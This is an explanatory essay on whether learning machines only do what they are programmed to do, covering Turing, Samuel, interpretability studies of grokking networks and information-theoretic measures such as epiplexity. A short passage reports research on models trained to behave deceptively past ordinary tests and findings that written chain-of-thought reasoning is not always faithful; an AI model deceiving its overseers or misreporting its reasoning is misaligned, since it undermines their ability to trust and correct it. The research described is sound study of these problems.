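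Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusion, although his own program was Wiener's main evidence. The two agreed on nearly all the facts, including that the program could outplay Samuel and that Samuel had written its learning rules. But Samuel asked whose aims the machine's behaviour served, and his answer was the programmer's. Wiener asked whether the programmer could still control the machine, and he said that learning machines escape from "completely effective control". Both are right about the bottle factory, where the aim is entirely the owner's but he still loses control of the result.

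Wiener and Samuel disagreed about the word "originality". Wiener used it for tactics and weights that nobody had foreseen. Samuel would not use it for anything a program produced by following its programmer's rules toward its programmer's aim, however well the program played checkers.

Samuel and Wiener may also have been picturing different machines. Samuel had built in a way to stop Alpha's learning and restore an earlier state by hand, which is enough when each move takes half a minute and someone is watching. Wiener was thinking about machines that would do damage before anyone decided to intervene.

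### Surprise and its critics

Ten years earlier, Turing had answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He admitted that this was mostly his own fault. He would calculate in a hurry, assuming for instance that the voltage at two points was the same, then forget the assumption and be surprised by the result.

Turing thought that people deny machines can surprise us because they assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the consequences of that fact. Anyone who believes this will see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences".

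A puzzle from the same paper shows what is wrong with the assumption, although Turing used it there to compare methods of search. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The wording determines the answer, but hardly anyone who reads it knows the answer at once. It is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. A machine that starts at 51 and tries each number in turn will reach it on the 31st attempt. The person who set the puzzle may have "put in" the answer, as Marks and his colleagues put in the strategy of the self-sacrificing dweebs, without knowing what it was.

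Lovelace denied that the engine could originate anything, and Turing replied that machines often surprised him. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, thinks this reply changed the subject. In *Taking Turing by surprise?* (2018), she calls it "a bit quick". She argues that people often fail to anticipate things because they can store and process only so much information, and that Turing was surprised in this way when he misjudged voltages. She contrasts this with surprise that makes people reconsider how they understand themselves or the world.

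*Can computers surprise us?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) applies this distinction to AlphaGo's move 37. The paper accepts that the move was more than trivially surprising, because experts had not foreseen its value and had to rethink their understanding of the game. But it argues that the move was still one of the many that the rules of Go allow, and that its significance came from the assumptions it upset. It adds that rainbows can also cause this deeper kind of surprise and nobody supposes that a rainbow originates anything, so even a profound surprise is not evidence of origination.

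Her own standard for origination is creative autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules or conventions one has received. A pupil who has mastered long division has only operational autonomy, and so does a computer that plays Go. To originate something, a person or machine has to interpret people's shared expectations and challenge them in a way those people can still understand. She wrote that learning machines arguably could not do this, so Lovelace had a point.

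This is a better account of origination than Samuel's because it does not require anyone to start from nothing. Delacroix considers that requirement a mistake, since people also form their norms from earlier ones. But she judged machines in 2021, before chatbots came into general use, and new evidence is needed on whether a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing can interpret shared expectations. Her criticism also does not refute Turing's remark about consequences. AlphaGo did not have to question the rules of Go to find a good move that its makers would have missed.

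### The pupil and the teacher

Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that Turing's real answer to Lovelace is in his discussion of learning machines. Readers have sometimes connected that discussion instead with what Turing called the mathematical objection, which starts from theorems showing that any given computer will fail on some questions. The layout of Turing's paper supports Abramson. Turing interrupts his reply to Lovelace to say that he will consider the whole question again under learning machines, and he returns to her by name near the start of that section. If Abramson is right, Delacroix has criticised the weaker of Turing's two replies.

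In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing described a machine whose instructions would change beyond recognition as it learned from experience, according to FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation*. He compared it to a pupil who learns from a tutor and then goes further through his own work. He returned to the subject on BBC radio in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), where he argued against the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you".

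The comparison with a pupil answers Lovelace directly. We don't assume that a pupil's work belongs to the teacher just because the teacher came first. In the 1950 paper, Turing asks how anyone can be sure that their own original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". A critic can reply that a pupil has a mind and a machine does not, but that objection depends on the machine's lack of a mind, not on the fact that someone else supplied its starting point.

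Turing proposed to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then to educate it. He considered it an important feature of such a machine that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this contrast, Turing thought it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

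The argument requires a machine that performs well even though its teacher does not fully understand it. The teacher's ignorance alone proves little, since a badly written program can also baffle its author. Turing remarked that most of the programs we could put into a machine would make it do things we can't make sense of. He did not have a machine that met both conditions in 1950. He had taught an experimental child machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success.

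Samuel's program came closer. Turing had worried that teaching only by rewards and punishments would be very slow, because the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. If Alpha had learned only from results, 28 games would have given it 28 lessons. In fact, about 20 moves in each game led to a change in its scoring, or some 560 over the series, and nobody had to judge any of those moves. Alpha corrected itself by comparing its scores before and after looking ahead. Samuel designed this process but did not work out the corrections himself, much as a tutor might set a pupil exercises that come with a way to check the answers.

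### True, but no limit

Some defenders of machine intelligence fully accept the premise of the limit view. In *Can Computers Think?* (1977), a Creative Computing magazine article adapted from two earlier essays on artificial intelligence, "a well-known researcher" calls it "indubitably true" that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, but denies that this has any of the implications people usually draw from it.

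The remark is often attributed to Herbert Simon, the economist and artificial intelligence pioneer, but the magazine does not name the researcher. The remark would be consistent with Simon's views, though that does not establish that he wrote it. In an interview with Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, he said he could see "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do.

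The article argues that people think, learn and create because of their biology and the ways experience changes it. A computer that did these things would do them because of its program. That program's behaviour would have to depend heavily on the task and the surroundings, and it would have to be able to diagnose its own failures and make changes to do better. It does not follow that the machine can be no more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer can predict what it will do. Those conclusions depend on assuming that someone who writes general rules for adapting can foresee their effects after millions of operations and much contact with the outside world, and that the programmer could carry out the same operations equally well in his own head.

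Samuel's case contradicts both assumptions. He could not predict which weights his rules would produce. No one could do in 30 seconds what the IBM 704 did, because it scored a position on sixteen features in about 7.5 milliseconds.

In *The Thinking Computer*, the computer scientist Bertram Raphael (1977) makes the same reply in more practical terms. He attacks what he calls the stupid computer myth, that a computer is an obedient slave that can do only what it is told. He agrees that this is literally true unless a circuit fails, but he denies that it restricts how intelligent a computer can be. If computers do what people tell them, he argues, then people who want smarter computers have to find out how to tell them to be smarter. He asks whether we can tell a computer how to learn, create or invent, and answers "Why not?" He suspects that Lovelace herself would have enjoyed working out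 how to order a machine to originate something.

Raphael has removed one argument for a limit, and there could be others. Asking "Why not?" encourages an attempt but doesn't show what it will produce. A program may fail to learn because its features are too crude, as Samuel's probably were for master play, or because nobody has found the right way to order it to learn. These are limits on particular programs, and we have to find them by building and testing the programs.

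Raphael's position is surprisingly close to Halpern's. Halpern would presumably count an order to learn as one more thing that people have found out how to tell a machine. But Halpern credits everything the machine does after that order to the people who knew how to give it, while Raphael thinks a machine that has been told how to learn could become smarter than it was. In Raphael's view, the machine shouldn't be called stupid just because someone told it to learn.

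## Is learned behaviour part of the programming?

Someone who holds the limit view can accept everything Samuel reported and still say that his machine only executed its programming. Whether that is true depends on whether "its programming" means the machine instructions, the training code or the trained parameters.

Suppose the courier firm uses its model after one step of training, with the weight at 2.2. Someone enters 5 kilometres, and the computer displays 11 minutes. To produce that answer, the processor followed machine instructions to fetch two numbers, multiply them and show the result. One of those numbers, 2.2, is the trained parameter. The training code that produced the 2.2 is no longer running, and the programmer could have deleted it.

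If "programming" means the machine instructions, the computer only executes its programming. But the instructions would be the same whether the weight were 1 or 400. Much larger networks are similar, since their instructions are mostly to multiply and add long lists of numbers. Knowing that the machine executes these instructions is almost no help in predicting what it will do.

The computer executed the training code too. That code doesn't mention any particular distance or time. Someone who reads it can see that training tends to reduce the error, but not what the model will predict for 5 kilometres.

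The trained parameter determines the prediction, so it makes some sense to call it part of the program. The programmer could paste the number into her formula, as "minutes = 2.2 × kilometres", and nobody who saw the line afterwards could tell whether she had chosen the 2.2 herself. But "programming" suggests a programmer, and no programmer chose the 2.2 or the weights that training gave Samuel's program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

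An argument that switches between these meanings of "program" can look sound. Its premises are that the computer only executes its program and that people wrote the program, and its conclusion is that people wrote whatever determines the machine's behaviour. The first premise is true of the machine instructions and the second is true of the training code, but the conclusion is false of the parameters.

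### Fixed rules and changing rules

Turing noted that the idea of a learning machine can seem paradoxical. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so the rules themselves never change, and it is hard to see what learning could alter. Turing agreed that these rules stay the same. He explained that learning changes other rules, which are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

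He did not spell out the parallel. A constitution sets out how a legislature makes laws, and the legislature can pass and repeal laws without changing that procedure. In the courier model, the rule for taking a training step corresponds to the constitution. "Allow 2.2 minutes per kilometre" corresponds to an ordinary law, which training on the next delivery record may change. Someone who has read only the training rule does not know how much time the model allows per kilometre, just as someone who has read only a constitution does not know the speed limit.

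This answer is consistent with the first premise of the limit view, because the machine always follows its fixed rules. It also explains how a programmer can know those rules perfectly and still be like the teacher Turing described, who is largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil. Turing added that the teacher might still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, and that the ignorance would be greatest late in the education of a machine that had started from a well-tried design.

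Earlier in the same paper, Turing wanted his imitation game to allow machines that work but that their engineers cannot satisfactorily describe, because their method was "largely experimental". He then restricted the game to digital computers, which follow explicit tables of instructions. Learning brings the same difficulty back, because the builders of a learning machine may be unable to describe satisfactorily how it works even though anyone can read its instructions.

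Turing also described a case where only the programmer knows the method. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. The makers of a trained network start out much like the people he challenged, since they can see the inputs and outputs but did not write the method. But they have a great advantage because they can also read every number in the network.

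### A network trained to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used this advantage on a small transformer they had trained to add whole numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. With modulus 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 50 + 70 gives 7 instead of 120.

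There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The input represented every number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 51 comes after 50. The network turned each symbol into a list of 128 adjustable values. It passed these through attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, and then through 512 simple units called neurons. Finally, it scored each of the 113 possible answers and chose the one with the highest score.

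The training code also included weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it the other way.

After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. It had memorised its examples, which is unsurprising because it had more than 200,000 weights to store fewer than 4,000 answers. The test results barely improved for thousands more passes. Then, at around 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

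The computer ran the same instructions to answer a question before training, after 1,400 training passes and after 14,000; only the network's weights differed. Before training, the network's answers were no better than guesses. After 1,400 passes it reproduced stored answers, and by 14,000 it was calculating the answers.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it calculated. The trained network places each number *a* on a circle, at an angle of *w* × *a*, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. With *k* = 14, each step from one number to the next turns 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees. To add two numbers, the network combines their cosines and sines according to two identities from school trigonometry:

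cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Take 50 + 70 with *k* = 14. Leaving out whole turns, 50 lies at 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940, and 70 lies at 242.1 degrees, with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884. The identities give

cosine of the sum: 0.341 × (−0.468) − 0.940 × (−0.884) ≈ 0.67

sine of the sum: 0.940 × (−0.468) + 0.341 × (−0.884) ≈ −0.74

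These are the cosine and sine of 312.2 degrees, the angle that represents 7. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the starting point.

To turn this position into an answer, the network compares it with the position of every candidate *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

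The result is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for all others, but sometimes only just. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 gets 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies and added up the results. Counting the five equally, which the trained network does only roughly, gives these scores for 50 + 70:

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
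| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

A pattern found in a network may have no effect on its answers, so the researchers tested this one by removing parts of the neurons' output. When they removed the cosine and sine signals of the five frequencies, the average penalty on the answers rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability. When they kept those signals and removed the rest of the output, the penalty halved.

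They also checked when the method had appeared during training. It had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the test results hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never showed this improvement.

This network does not exceed anyone, since the trigonometric identities it uses are centuries old and one line of ordinary code gives the same answers. But the researchers had not put trigonometry into the training code, and finding it in the weights took them a lot of manual work. Halpern predicted that a trained network's method, once understood, would turn out to be just more software. He was right here that the method contains nothing mysterious, but no programmer had written it.

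The code did not determine the details of the method either. Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other random seeds, the numbers a computer uses to generate random choices such as the starting weights. All four networks added angles on circles, but at different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53.

### How much the training leaves open

Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported a bigger difference in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some added angles, a method they called Clock, while others used a different method they called Pizza.

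An ordinary clock face shows how Pizza works. On a clock, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. If we draw a line between the two numbers in each pair, its midpoint lies from the centre towards 2 for the first two pairs and towards 8, in the opposite direction, for the third. All three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Every sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by checking which line the midpoint is on.

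This fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint for 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle were not opposite on another. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8 per cent of the pairs, and three circles together gave it for 91.4 per cent.

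Which method a network learned depended mainly on its width and on how far the researchers let attention vary with the input. Networks learned Clock when attention was fully active and Pizza when it was held constant. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

This shows that the task and the examples do not determine which algorithm training produces, and that a small change in settings can determine it, even when nobody had predicted the change's effect. The researchers had changed the settings between runs, so the result does not show that identical training can lead to different algorithms.

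McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed even that. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that all these networks carry out one general scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of plausible ones, and a few frequencies together narrow it to one. In the table above, frequency 14 hardly separates 15 from 7, but frequency 35 separates them easily.

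Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks published by Zhong and colleagues. They found the same disc-shaped pattern in the first layer of neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock algorithm, as described in 2023, could exist in theory but does not occur naturally. They also disagree with Nanda and colleagues about what the individual neurons compute.

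If they are right, the results of training vary less than they seemed to in 2023, because the frequencies change from run to run but the general scheme does not. That would support the limit view only if the scheme came from the programmers, and it may come from addition itself. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network will arrange its numbers along a closed loop once it has sufficiently learned that order and grouping don't affect a sum. The programmers chose addition as the task, but they did not give addition these properties.

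### Reading a large language model

For the small network, the researchers could at least write a one-line rule that gives the correct answer to every question. Nobody can do this for a language model, which also has billions of parameters or more. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those parameters do.

One of the main tools of interpretability research is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Ideally, each item, or feature, corresponds to something a person would recognise. According to Barez and colleagues, this worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Researchers have also traced circuits, which are groups of components that together do a particular job, such as working out who receives something in a sentence.

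Researchers can use some of these findings to push a model's answers in a chosen direction, by adding a signal to its internal activity, and to change some of the facts it has stored. In one line of work, researchers trained models to behave deceptively in ways that ordinary tests missed, but a detector could pick up traces of the deception in the models' internal activity.

But the survey concludes that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. A detailed circuit-tracing method from 2025 can take thousands of hours of processor time just to prepare for a model with nine billion parameters, and the largest models have far more parameters.

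The explanations researchers do have may be incomplete or wrong. Many come from studying a simpler network that imitates part of the model, but two networks can produce the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues give a cautionary example from group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A 2023 paper explained how networks perform these operations, a 2024 paper called that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete.

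Programmers also lose track of ordinary software, but someone had a reason for each line of an old payroll program and might still be available to explain it. Training sets the parameters of a model, and no one has a reason for each value.

Unlike the addition network, a language model can give an explanation in plain words when asked how it reached an answer, but that explanation is also a product of training. Most written explanations of addition describe adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. A model trained to predict human text is likely to repeat that description whether or not it adds that way itself, because next-word training compares its output only with human text, not with its own calculations.

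Barez and colleagues list the idea that models have privileged access to their own workings among the field's hypotheses, and they discuss ways of checking a model's reports about itself. They also cite *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*, a 2026 paper by Iván Arcuschin and others, which found that the reasoning models write out on the way to an answer does not always match what produced the answer. Some of these accounts may be correct, but researchers need outside evidence to know which ones are. People have a similar problem explaining how they recognise a face.

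### Do human choices fix the result?

A defender of the limit view can grant that nobody wrote the parameters but reply that people chose everything that produced them, including the architecture (the layout of the network), the objective and the data. On this view, learned behaviour is still indirectly the programmers' work.

The addition experiments support this reply. People chose to use weight decay, and without it the network would have continued to reproduce only its training examples. Zhong and colleagues could switch between what they took to be two algorithms by changing one setting. Training is a calculation, so the same code, data and seed should produce the same weights, apart from small differences in how machines round numbers. The researchers had also fixed the correct answer to all 12,769 questions before they started.

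So human choices, together with arithmetic and a seed that nobody picked for its effects, determined the result. But a person can determine an outcome without knowing or specifying it. An electoral law and a pile of ballots determine who wins an election, yet nobody says that the people who drafted the law chose the winner. We would say so if they had known how each district would vote and drawn the boundaries to suit one candidate. The law and the ballots determine the winner in both cases, but only in the second did the drafters know what would follow and choose the law for that reason.

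By this standard, whoever started the run that ended with frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 determined those numbers but did not specify them. They could not have named the numbers beforehand, and they did not pick the seed to get them. Someone who insists that they must have known the numbers because they had the code and the data makes the mistake, which Turing pointed out, of assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

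The objective did not specify the method either. The network that had memorised the answers and the network that calculated them were both right on the training pairs, so both did what the researchers had asked. They differed on the 70 per cent of pairs not used in training. Weight decay favoured calculation, but Nanda and colleagues learned how only by analysing the network's internal workings.

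The limit view does become stronger as people learn more about training. A programmer who has read Zhong and colleagues can produce the network they called Pizza by holding attention constant, and has then fully chosen the outcome. McCracken and colleagues predict that the number of frequencies will grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so a programmer can now foresee roughly how many a network will use, though not which ones. Similar knowledge about language models would let their makers specify more of the models' learned behaviour.

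At present that knowledge covers very little of what a language model does. Its makers select more text than they could ever read, and they can't write down the correct reply to most requests. They can also control the model's behaviour by testing the finished model and training it further when they dislike what they find. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it refuses to explain how to build a bomb has specified that refusal, even without knowing which parameters produce it. This method works only for behaviour that someone thought to test.

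## Can a computation yield more than was put into it?

Two mathematical theorems closely resemble Samuel's principle that a machine gives out only what someone has put in. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these theorems with the case of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess without learning from human games. AlphaZero started with the rules and a learning algorithm that is simple to describe, and ended with megabytes of learned parameters. Yet by the measures of information used in the two theorems, it seems to have learned almost nothing.

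### Information about something unknown

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured information by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a parcel came from one of four equally likely depots. It takes two yes-or-no answers to find out which, so the uncertainty is two bits. If two depots are north of a river and two are south, a label that shows only the side of the river removes one bit and leaves one.

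Call the depot W, the torn label X, and whatever a computer prints after processing the label Y. The data processing inequality is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I(X; W), the mutual information between X and W, is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. For the torn label it is one bit, so no program can extract more than one bit about the depot from the label. A program can extract less, for example if it only counts the letters on the label. The inequality also holds for programs that use random numbers, as long as Y depends on the depot only through the label.

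This limit supports the data-limit view on many questions of fact. If nothing in a model's training data bears on what two people said in private in 1743, no amount of computation will recover their conversation.

The inequality sets no such limit on questions whose answers follow from a definition. The fiftieth Bernoulli number has only one possible value, so its uncertainty in Shannon's theory is zero even before anyone has calculated it. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, whether the machine prints the correct fraction or nonsense.

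### The shortest description

Algorithmic information theory assigns information to a single object, whether or not it was produced at random. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount that does not depend on *x*. A million digits that repeat the pattern 01 have a very low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the record can print it is below one in a million.

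If a function *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*

where K(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that carries out *f*, and *c* is the fixed cost of joining two programs together. Take 1,000 coin tosses as *x*, and let *f* be the instruction to write them out a thousand times, which might take 100 bits. The output is a million digits long, but its complexity is only about 1,100 bits plus *c*.

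For a trained network, *f* is the training code, and *x* is the training data and the random seed. The network that learned to add modulo 113 had more than 200,000 weights, but their shortest description is no longer than the combined length of the training code, a short rule for producing the sums, and the seed, plus *c*. If "put in" means supplying a description from which someone could compute the result, Samuel's principle is true.

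As with Marks's cakes, though, people can put in a result in this sense without knowing it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post by kothasuhas (2025), gives the example of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A short program could go through every finite string of symbols and print each one that Lean accepts. Its programmer has put in every theorem that Lean could ever check, including any that mathematicians have been trying to prove for centuries. She still can't prove any of those, and the program won't help her much, because there are too many strings to go through. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and most interesting proofs are longer than that.

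### What the programmer did not supply

The bound on complexity counts the program, the data and any random numbers as inputs, regardless of who supplied them. For a large model, most of the input did not come from the programmers.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used a public collection of text containing about 210 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading it at four tokens a second, day and night, would take more than 1,600 years. Other people wrote this text, so those who hold the data-limit view can say that somebody already knew what was in it. But if an unattended weather station records the temperature every minute for a year, a model can learn from readings that nobody has looked at. In the data processing inequality, W is then the weather and X is the station's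 log, so neither represents what a person knows.

Randomness is the other input. Turing described computers with a random element, which could execute an instruction such as "throw a die and store the result". A tiny program on such a computer can print a million digits with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound still holds because the throws count as input, but the programmer did not supply them.

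Random numbers alone make an output new but not informative. Throwing a die that has no connection with the parcel doesn't help anyone work out which depot the parcel came from. A random guess becomes useful if there is a way to check it. Turing saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He thought a learning machine should probably include a random element, because a search in a fixed order may have to go through an enormous block with no solutions first.

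Random search does badly on Turing's own number puzzle. Only one of the 149 candidates is correct, so guessing at random takes 149 attempts on average, while counting up from 51 takes 31. But Turing expected learning problems to have very many satisfactory solutions, and he pointed out that evolution also searches at random. Such a search generates candidates that nobody chose and keeps those that pass a check.

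### Solving checkers

Extra data and random numbers can explain why a machine's output contains more information than its programmers supplied, but not how people learned whether the first player in checkers wins, loses or draws when neither side makes a mistake. The rules alone determine that result. Pieces move one square diagonally forward, kings can also move backward, and a player who can capture must do so. Nobody had proved what the result was until *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced that it is a draw.

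Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team worked forward from the start of the game and backward from the end. Working backward, they began with the 120 positions that have one piece on the board, all wins for the side that owns the piece. They then solved the 6,972 two-piece positions by checking which solved positions the legal moves led to, and continued this way up to ten pieces. The resulting database covers 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes.

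Search programs followed lines of play from the start of the game until they could prove a result, usually by reaching the database. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, because the others were duplicates or could not affect the answer. The stored proof has about ten million positions, and each required a search through about ten million more. The forward search therefore covered roughly 10^14 positions, or one in every five million in the game.

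The project to solve checkers paused from 1997 to 2001, although Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reported that dozens of computers had worked night and day for 18 years. The databases took from 1989 to 1996 to reach eight pieces, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved*, Schaeffer then suspended the project because he did not have enough computing power to go further. When the team started again, they recomputed those seven years of work in a month. More than 200 processors ran at once at the peak in 1992, and an average of 50 computers ran throughout the final year.

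In algorithmic terms, all this work produced almost no information. The answer is one of three possibilities, so stating it takes at most 1.6 bits, and a short program that tries every line of play would eventually print it. Even the 237 gigabytes have low complexity, since the code that generated them is far shorter. But anyone who deleted them would have to do the calculation again. To save storage, the team kept only the top part of the proof, since a complete one would have taken up many tens of terabytes. When someone asks about a line that runs past the stored part, a computer works out the rest in about two minutes per search.

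Both theorems assume a reasoner who can do any calculation without effort. For that reasoner, the rules of checkers and the game's value (its result under perfect play) are the same information. People knew the rules for generations without knowing the value, which illustrates Turing's point that a mind does not learn all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

People who hold the limit view might reply that human experts contributed more than the rules. Grandmasters had correctly suspected for decades that the game was a draw, but they could not prove it. The team also used one line of best play from human literature to choose where the search would begin, which saved time but was not necessary for the proof. When the team compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, the only errors they found were minor ones in the human analysis. So working out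 the consequences of what people supplied can give them knowledge they did not have, which is one of the things an opponent of the limit view has to show.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that depends on how much computing the observer can do. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

Let X be a set of data from some source and T the time allowed. Consider every program P that can, within that time, assign probabilities to the data sets the source might produce and generate samples according to those probabilities. The cost of describing the data with P is

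|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits it takes to specify the actual data to someone who already has the program. It is small if the program predicts the data well. Among all the permitted programs, the one with the lowest total cost is called P*. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and its other term is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

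The following invented figures are for a million digits produced by a simple process that takes very long to simulate:

| Program | Running time | Length in bits | Bits to specify the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the digits as coin tosses | 1 second | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Use a catalogue of recurring patterns | 1 hour | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 |
| Simulate the process exactly | 100 years | 500 | 0 | 500 |

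An observer with one day does best with the catalogue, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. An observer with two centuries can run the simulation instead, so the epiplexity is only 500 bits. The observer with less time therefore has to learn far more information than the process that produced the digits contains. On this account, AlphaZero is like the catalogue, because a player with unlimited time could work out every chess position from the rules and would not need megabytes of parameters.

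Finzi and colleagues prove that a computation can increase random information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short seed into a long string of digits that no reasonably fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. In Shannon's terms, the string has no more information than the seed, but its time-bounded entropy nearly equals its length. Its epiplexity is close to zero. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

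The evidence on structure comes mostly from experiments. One used a row of 64 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. Transformers were trained to predict what a random starting row would look like after 48 steps.

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour, so 48 steps move the starting pattern 48 places to the right. The model learned this almost immediately and then had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30 it made no progress, as if the final rows were random. Under rule 54 its predictions kept improving as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced a lot that the model could learn.

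In another experiment, the model learned a method that the program generating its data did not use. That program produced sequences of eight symbols by looking up in a table how likely each symbol was to follow another. The researchers gave the model the table with parts missing. To predict well, it had to use the parts it was given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, and its final score matched the best possible from combining the two. The generating program had the whole table, so it never estimated anything. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader trying to predict the name has to reason from the clues.

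### How much epiplexity explains

All of this is consistent with the older theorems, which limit quantities other than epiplexity. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a 2026 paper on machine learning in physics, states that deterministic processing cannot increase Shannon or Kolmogorov information but can make structure explicit for observers who could not access it before.

Finzi and colleagues chose a definition under which computation creates information. A sceptic can object to that choice, but the definition matches what people need when they have to do the calculation themselves. Measurement is a more serious difficulty, because nobody can search through all possible programs. The researchers therefore estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the prediction error during training exceeded its final level, and they acknowledge that it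 is not rigorous. It typically gives values several times larger than their stricter method, although the two tend to rank data sets similarly. The estimates also depend on how a computer represents the data, and a different way of encoding images raised their epiplexity considerably.

The theorem that data with high epiplexity exist guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, which is far less than the experiments suggest for human text. The case that computation creates large amounts of learnable structure therefore depends on measurements.

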